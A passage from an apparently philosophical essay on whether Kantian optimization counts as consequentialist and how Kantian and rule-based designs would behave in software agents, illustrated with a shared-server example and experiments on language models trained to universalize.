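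This reply is convincing if preferences are only a summary of choices. Someone who thinks preferences are states of mind could look for other evidence, for example by asking players for their reasons, as Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre did.

Roemer's description also has an advantage with multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Salonia can again describe this as a Nash equilibrium between people with suitable preferences, but he has to define those preferences relative to the equilibrium, so he would have to give the same two people different preferences if they started from different contributions. On Roemer's account, they keep the same preferences and ask the same question about scaling contributions up or down.

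This dispute doesn't change the answer about consequentialism. Whether we attribute universalization to a person's preferences or to her way of optimizing, her choices don't follow from a ranking of actual results.

### Magical thinking

Critics sometimes suspect that people who universalize are confused about cause and effect. Istrate reports that Jon Elster sees "magical thinking" in Kantian optimization, because people act as if they could influence outcomes beyond their control. Robert Frank calls it "voodoo causation".

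Some people may think this way. *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2014) describes players who behave as if their expectations about their opponents varied with their own choices, and uses this idea to explain behaviour in several well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) also gives axioms that specify exactly which behaviour the model predicts.

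A magical thinker can be a consequentialist in the economists' sense, because she ranks actions by the results she expects, including the effect she believes her choice has on what the other player does. A person who universalizes need not believe her choice has this effect. She may refuse to drop a wrapper because of what the street would look like if everybody littered, without expecting that dropping it would cause anyone else to litter.

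It can be hard to tell from a player's choices whether she cares about universalized outcomes or only about her own expected payoff. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma believes that the other will copy her with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise choose independently. Her expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting then equal the utilities that *homo moralis* assigns to these actions with a weight of $\kappa$.

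An experimenter could tell people with preferences for universalization from magical thinkers by asking what they expect. Salonia points out that people with these preferences have ordinary beliefs, which don't change with their own choice. In his game, the player who goes left under the second belief knows he will get nothing. A magical thinker would go left only if she thought this might lead the other player to go left too.

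A player may also have good evidence that other people will choose as she does, perhaps because they reason in the same way. She can use that evidence to predict their behaviour without magical thinking, since she need not believe that her choice causes theirs.

### Is the word "consequentialist" too easy to apply?

Universalization becomes consequentialist in the economists' sense if we count imagined outcomes as consequences. Salonia called this "Extended Consequentialism" in an earlier draft of his paper. A person who satisfies it ranks actions by pairs of results, one actual and one counterfactual. This still rules out some choices, because she must be indifferent between actions that lead to the same pair. But if we also counted the chosen action as one of its own consequences, we could describe any choice as the pursuit of a preferred outcome, so any choice would count as consequentialist.

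Some philosophers restate duty-based theories as rankings of outcomes, a practice they call "consequentializing". Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, does this for the duty not to treat people merely as means. A consequentialist who wanted to minimize murders would have to permit a murder that prevented several others. But Portmore argues that a consequentialist can give each person a different ranking of outcomes, one that gives special importance to how she herself treats others now.

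He calls his theory Kantsequentialism. It works like this:

1. People are ends in themselves, so we owe them respect.
2. Because we owe them respect, each of us should aim not to treat anyone merely as a means.
3. This aim generally has priority over others, so each of us should usually prefer the outcome in which she does not treat someone merely as a means.
4. An act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a prospect that the agent ought to prefer.

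On this theory, you may not murder one person to prevent the mafia from murdering five. But Portmore would allow the murder if it were the only way to prevent hundreds of other murders. He therefore rejects Kant's claim that people have a dignity beyond all price.

Portmore could bring his verdicts closer to Kant's by giving the aim absolute priority, but his explanation would still be different. A strict duty rules out an act whatever the agent's aims are. For Portmore, the act is wrong because the agent ought to prefer an alternative, given the aims she ought to have.

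In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore defines act consequentialism as the view that what ultimately makes an act right is that no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The ranking may itself depend on a duty of respect. A commenter on the post accepted that Kantsequentialism counts as consequentialist but said that it "just mimics deontology". In the commenter's view, people with genuine duties sometimes act because of a feature of their situation, such as a promise they have made, rather than to bring anything about.

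This definition is broad enough to include ethical egoism, but it excludes rule consequentialism. It also excludes Kantian optimization, since a Kantian optimizer doesn't choose by the outcome of her own act. We could make Kantian optimization fit the definition by ranking actual outcomes by whether she did what she would like everyone to do. But an outcome would then rank highly because her action had passed the universalization test, so the ranking would explain nothing.

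### What a narrower definition would exclude

Kantsequentialism is a problem for the argument that Kantian optimization can't be Kantian because it is consequentialist. If a theory based on respect for persons can also be consequentialist, the argument fails unless the critic defines "consequentialist" more narrowly.

Portmore mentions several narrower definitions. One requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same for everyone, which excludes Kantsequentialism but also selfish Kantian optimizers, because each ranks outcomes by her own payoff. Another requires that only the ranking be foundational. This excludes Kantsequentialism, because its duty of respect is more basic than the ranking. It might also exclude rule consequentialists whose basic aim is to act in ways they can defend impartially.

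A better definition for the critics' purpose would count imagined outcomes but not let their ranking depend on a prior duty. The table compares it with the other definitions. "Yes" means the theory is consequentialist under the definition on the left.

| What the definition requires | Classical utilitarianism | Rule utilitarianism | Selfish Kantian optimization | Kantsequentialism | Kant's universal law test |
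|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choices follow from a ranking of actual material results** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **An act is right because of how its own outcome ranks** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| **A ranking of actual or imagined outcomes, the same for everyone, determines what is right** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **A ranking of actual or imagined outcomes, not based on a prior duty, determines what is right** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

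The last definition includes Roemer's theory because a Kantian optimizer can rank the possible outcomes by her own payoff before she knows what she ought to do. It excludes Kant's test because a maxim fails that test when universalizing it leads to a contradiction, not when the outcome ranks low.

Critics who adopt this definition can therefore say that Kantian optimization is consequentialist and Kant's test is not. But the definition may also exclude some rule consequentialists. If a rule consequentialist prefers fair outcomes, and an outcome is fair only when people have met their obligations to each other, her ranking of outcomes also depends on a prior duty.

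## What depends on the label when the principle is built into a machine?

To build one of these theories into a machine, a programmer has to turn it into a procedure that takes in information and returns a decision. The table describes a possible design for each theory.

| Design | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction filter** | A maxim, and facts about what would happen if everyone acted on it | Look for a contradiction between the maxim and its universal law | Permitted or forbidden |
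| **Kantian optimizer** | One user's payoffs, and a list of actions that everyone could take together | Find the common action with the highest payoff for that user | One action, unless there is a tie |
| **Code follower** | The payoffs of everyone affected, and a standard for weighing them | Find the code with the best results if everyone followed it | Whatever the code prescribes |

### Three users of one server

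Suppose a student, a shop and a clinic share a server that can process 24 units of work an hour. Each has a software agent that requests capacity for the next hour, and the agents send their requests at the same time. If they request more than 24 units in total, the server stalls and processes nothing. The student can use 4 units, worth 2 each to him. The shop can use 12, worth 1 each, and the clinic can use 16, worth 3 each. Together they could use 32 units, so at least one of them must get less than it can use.

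If the agents are Kantian optimizers, each requests the number of units it would like all three to request. That number is 8, the most they can all request without stalling the server, though the student would be equally happy with any common request from 4 to 8. The student's agent then holds 4 units that he can't use. If "the same action" instead means requesting the same fraction of what one's user can use, all three agents prefer three-quarters, and no capacity goes to waste.

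A code follower that maximizes total value serves the most valuable work first, so the clinic gets all it can use, then the student does, and the shop gets the rest.

| Design | Student | Shop | Clinic | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kantian optimizers, same number of units** | 8 (uses 4) | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| **Kantian optimizers, same fraction of need** | 3 | 9 | 12 | 51 |
| **Code followers, highest total** | 4 | 4 | 16 | 60 |

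The code follower's answer depends on its standard of value. If the designers gave priority to the user with the lowest payoff, and then to the next lowest, the student would get 4 units, the shop 12 and the clinic only 8.

The contradiction filter allows more than one way to divide the server. It rejects the maxim "request everything my user can use, so that all the work gets done", because the server would stall if all three agents acted on it. But "request what my user can use, up to a third of the server, to get work done" passes, as do "request three-quarters of what my user can use, to get work done" and a maxim of serving the most valuable work first.

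Agents that act on different permitted maxims can still stall the server. If the student's agent follows the rule about a third of the server and the other two follow the rule about three-quarters, the student's agent requests 4 units and the others request 9 and 12. The total is 25, one unit too many. A programmer who uses the filter must therefore also give the agents a way to settle on the same permitted maxim.

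### What the designers decide

The designs differ in whose interests count. Suppose the shop's work becomes more urgent and rises in value to 4 a unit. Code followers that maximize total value would give the shop 12 units, the clinic 12 and the student none. Kantian optimizers would keep requesting the same amounts, because each counts only its own user's payoff.

Counting everyone's interests requires information that users may have reason to falsify. A shop that claimed its work was worth 4 a unit when it was worth 1 would get 12 units instead of 4. Agents that all request the same number of units need to know only the server's capacity and the number of agents.

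People outside the interaction may need protection too. Suppose the server also runs a telephone helpline, using whatever capacity the agents don't request. The helpline needs 4 units, each worth 5 to the callers, who have no agents of their own. Kantian optimizers still request all 24 units, so the helpline gets nothing. With the original values, a code follower that counts the callers leaves 4 units for the helpline and gives 16 to the clinic, 4 to the student and none to the shop.

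The filter doesn't protect the callers either. If all three agents request three-quarters of what their users can use, they still get their work done, so there is no contradiction. The filter could forbid this only if it had more information, such as that the users depend on the helpline. A programmer could instead add a version of Kant's humanity formula, or a rule that reserves capacity for the helpline.

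The designers also choose how to describe the actions, and the Kantian optimizer's answer depends on this choice, as it did with the two countries' emissions. Somebody has to write the maxim for the filter. The student's request for 4 units fails if the maxim is "request everything I can use", but passes if it is "request what I can use, up to a third of the server". Code followers that maximize total value need a way to compare users' gains instead.

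### Programs that test maxims

Researchers have worked on the contradiction filter for decades. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways a machine might apply the categorical imperative. It could check maxims for mere consistency, use commonsense reasoning in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, or revise a whole set of commitments to keep it coherent. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns in its abstract that a consistency test may be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. On the server, for example, three agents can consistently request everything their users can use. A contradiction appears only when the test also covers what the requests are for.

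In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) wrote the formula of universal law as an axiom in a logic of obligation and added it to Isabelle, a program that helps people find and check proofs. Singh used Korsgaard's practical reading of the formula, which takes purposes into account. A maxim in this system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and it fails if everyone adopting it would defeat the goal.

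With this axiom, Isabelle could prove that lying is wrong, assuming that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it. It could also prove that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Singh wrote eight tests of whether a system like this is faithful to Kantian ethics, including whether its obligations can contradict each other. Singh's system passed all eight, and Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two. But Singh had also used the tests to develop the system, so passing them isn't independent evidence that it works.

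Singh does not consider the system ready for use. Someone still has to translate a real situation into a maxim, and a badly chosen maxim can let a wrong action pass the test. In Singh's example, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of the maxim, partly to prevent this kind of tailoring. An agent $a$ may act on a maxim $M$ if

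$$\Gamma,\ \text{Wills}(a, UL(M)) \wedge \text{Wills}(a, M) \nvdash \bot.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the system's set of facts, and $UL(M)$ is the law that everyone with the same purpose acts the same way. The symbols $\nvdash \bot$ mean that no contradiction follows. So the system checks whether a contradiction follows if the agent wills both the law and her own maxim.

Olson works through the case of Karli, who makes a false promise to her friend Jan to get money for travel. The system has three facts: someone else wants money for travel, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and nobody believes promises to repay if anyone makes false ones. Together with the universal law, these facts imply that Karli wills both that her promise will get her the money and that it won't. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone.

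These proofs depend heavily on the facts supplied. The assumption that a single false promise destroys all trust is too strong, and Olson admits that promising survives occasional breaches. He plans to add concepts such as "few" and "most". But without a fact linking false promises to disbelief, his proof fails and the system permits the false promise. Olson adds a default rule that a maxim is impermissible if the system can't prove it permissible. This doesn't help, because his definition makes a maxim permissible whenever the available facts produce no contradiction.

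His method of universalizing maxims would also cause problems on the server. To turn Karli's maxim into a law, the system replaces "Jan" with "some agent". If a programmer writes the clinic's maxim as "request 16 units to get work done", the method also replaces "16 units" with "some number of units". Everyone can request some number of units without stalling the server, so the maxim passes. The student's maxim of requesting 4 units and the shop's maxim of requesting 12 pass for the same reason, but the three requests together stall the server. If the programmer had described each action as "request everything my user can use", the filter could have rejected all three.

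Olson also derives a duty to help, but the duty has a strange purpose, which is not the reason people ought to help each other. In his system, an action is obligatory for a purpose if leaving it undone for that purpose is impermissible. He proves that it is impermissible for Karli to help nobody in order to have time for leisure. It follows that she must help someone in order to have time for leisure.

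Olson agrees with Singh that choosing the right description is a problem. He takes the maxim as given and says that human moral judgment may still be needed to formulate it.

### What is a machine's maxim?

To build a machine that tests its own conduct, designers need something to serve as its maxim, the principle it actually acts on.

One candidate is the machine's code, which is precise and which anyone with access can inspect. But a line that makes an agent request 8 units doesn't include the reason for the request, and a neural network's code consists largely of numbers rather than stated principles.

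Another candidate is its policy, meaning what it would do in every situation it might face. Testers can observe much of a policy by trying the machine in different situations, and they can universalize it by running several copies together. A policy doesn't specify an end either. One agent might request 4 units for the student because he can't use more, while another requests 4 to leave more for others. Testers could tell them apart by trying a case where the student could use 10 units, because the first agent would then request 10.

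A language model, a program trained to produce text, can also state a reason for what it does. Its statement can include the action, the circumstances and the end, so it is easy to put through a filter, but it may not match what the model does. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-4o to maximize its own payoff and then tested it in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. It always cooperated when it moved first. In one of the games, based on its own average predictions about the other player, the expected payoff was 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. If it had stated the maxim "cooperate to get the most points", the filter would have tested a principle that didn't explain its behaviour.

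A planning program with an explicit goal is an easier case, because it stores the goal separately from the action it selects, so a filter can check the two together. But a person has usually chosen the goal, and her maxim is the least controversial one to test, since Kant's formula applies to her decision whether or not her software can have maxims. For example, an engineer might try to attract customers by releasing agents that request as much server capacity as they can. If all engineers did the same, the server would stall and her product would attract nobody.

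### Looking for the best common action

A Kantian optimizer needs no maxim, but it must find the best common action. In the server example this takes only simple arithmetic, but it can be very hard when there are many actions and the players can randomize. Istrate proves that it is NP-hard, even for two players in a symmetric game, to decide whether the players could each expect at least a given payoff if they randomized in the same way. No known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the number of actions grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

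An example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that a game has many actions and that some pairs of actions are linked. Both players get 1 if they choose two different actions that are linked, and otherwise they get 0. Their best common strategy is to find the largest group of actions in which every action is linked to every other, and to choose evenly among them. With $k$ actions in the group, each player expects

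$$1 - \frac{1}{k},$$

which is the chance that they choose different actions. To find the best strategy, they therefore have to find the largest such group, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

This result concerns the hardest games. Istrate shows that the problem is easy in symmetric games where players get something only by choosing the same action, because the players gain nothing by randomizing. The result for the hardest games also doesn't favour rule utilitarianism, because a rule utilitarian program that treats the players of a symmetric game alike has to solve the same problem.

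Mane and Ratnaparkhi (2023), in *Peer-to-Peer Network*, apply Kantian optimization to file sharing, where free riding is common. They cite a finding that nearly 85 per cent of users of the Gnutella network shared no files. In their model, two people each decide whether to share. If both share, each gets 0. If neither shares, both lose something. If only one shares, the sharer loses $\varsigma$ and the other gains 1.

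Mane and Ratnaparkhi conclude that Kantian optimizers cooperate even if they meet only once. But if $\varsigma$ is less than 1, they would sometimes refuse to share, for the same reason that a Kantian optimizer sometimes defects in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if $\varsigma$ is 0.5 and each loses 0.25 when neither shares, two Kantian optimizers would each refuse a third of the time.

### Language models that universalize

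Recent experiments test language models instead of purpose-built programs. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of five language-model agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing for a full year in 53 per cent of runs.

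Piatti and colleagues then gave the agents a prompt describing what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The resource lasted four months longer on average, and efficiency rose by 24 per cent. But the prompt also stated how much the agents could safely take. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions, so the agents may simply have benefited from this information. Giving some agents the safe amount without mentioning what everyone else might do could separate the two effects.

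The prompt doesn't help every model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that it didn't improve results in the fishing game for the Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In each example, the correct answer was what Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* would choose with equal weights on expected and universalized payoffs. A model fine-tuned only on such examples could be universalizing, or it could just have become more cooperative.

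One of their test games helps to distinguish these possibilities. If both players cooperate, each gets 45. If the first mover cooperates and the second defects, they get 10 and 90, an average of 50. A player who doesn't know whether she will move first would therefore want the first mover to cooperate and the second to defect. When the other player had cooperated, the original GPT-4o also cooperated in 90 per cent of runs of this game, and the retrained model in only 32 per cent. But the retrained model did so in 100 per cent of runs of five other games, where mutual cooperation paid more on average than cooperation followed by defection. This suggests that it had learned something about universalization.

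The training didn't reproduce the intended preferences exactly. Lu and colleagues estimated that training raised the model's weight on universalization from 0.05 to 0.41, short of the target of 0.5. They also estimated that the retrained model put a weight of 0.44 on not getting more than the other player, although the worked examples gave this no weight. They treat these figures as summaries of the model's behaviour, not measurements of what happens inside it.

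#### A moral seller

Lu and colleagues also had their models act as competing sellers. If each seller maximized its own profit in a single round, both would charge 1.47. Their joint profit would be highest if both charged 1.93, so full Kantian optimizers would choose that price. Two sellers who weighted expected and universalized profit equally would settle on about 1.71 in a single round.

The model trained on universalization charged less than we would expect from this theory. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, it charged less than both the original model and the version trained to be selfish. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, it often charged less than 1.47. These results come from three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt, and sellers who meet repeatedly may behave differently from sellers who meet once. Still, the benefit to buyers didn't come from the model following its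 training formula, because that formula favours higher prices.

The other designs would handle the sellers' case differently. A code follower that counted the buyers' gains equally with the sellers' profits would charge 1, the cost of producing each unit. The contradiction filter might forbid a seller to undercut its rival to take the rival's customers, because two sellers can't both succeed in this. That would rule out the competition that keeps prices low.

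A model's behaviour also depends on its earlier training. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared seven families of models in a public-good game where agents could pay to reward or punish each other. Traditional models cooperated consistently, but cooperation among models designed for step-by-step reasoning declined or was inconsistent. Lu and colleagues likewise found that the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

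### When the label makes no difference

An engineer might object that a machine doesn't need a philosophical label. Once she has specified whose payoffs count, which actions are available and how the machine chooses, calling the design "Kantian" or "rule-consequentialist" doesn't change what the machine does. If two programs always return the same output, users have no reason to care which philosophy each is based on.

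The label "Kantian" can also mislead people into expecting a seller's software to treat buyers fairly, although a Kantian optimizer would charge them the cartel price. The word could describe either a filter that permits many actions or an optimizer that looks for one. The engineer could learn from a specification which of these she had.

The engineer is right about programs that always behave alike, but tests can show only that programs behave alike in the cases tested. Lu and colleagues asked their models whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The original model, the selfish version and the version trained on universalization all answered yes every time. Lu and colleagues point out that these answers can't show whether the models had learned different preferences.

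A further question did separate them. The models rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The selfish version's average rating was 87.5 out of 100 if it imagined travelling with a coworker, but only 20 if it imagined travelling with a family member. The version trained on universalization gave about 66 in both cases. (Its training formula contains nobody's payoff but its own, so it isn't obvious why it should treat a coworker and a family member alike.)

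Knowing the theories behind a label can help engineers find cases where a Kantian optimizer and a code follower behave differently. If three identical users share the server, both can give each user 8 units, and an engineer who tested only this case would see no difference. An engineer who knew how the theories differ would also test users with unequal needs, and people without agents.

Labels matter more when a specification is incomplete. Suppose the designers recorded only that the server's agents should be "Kantian", and the owner later adds the helpline. The agents leave no capacity for it, and the callers complain. The agents are working correctly if the designers meant Roemer's theory, but the designers may have to change the software if they meant a theory that forbids treating people merely as means. They could have settled this without mentioning Kant by specifying whether people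 without agents count.
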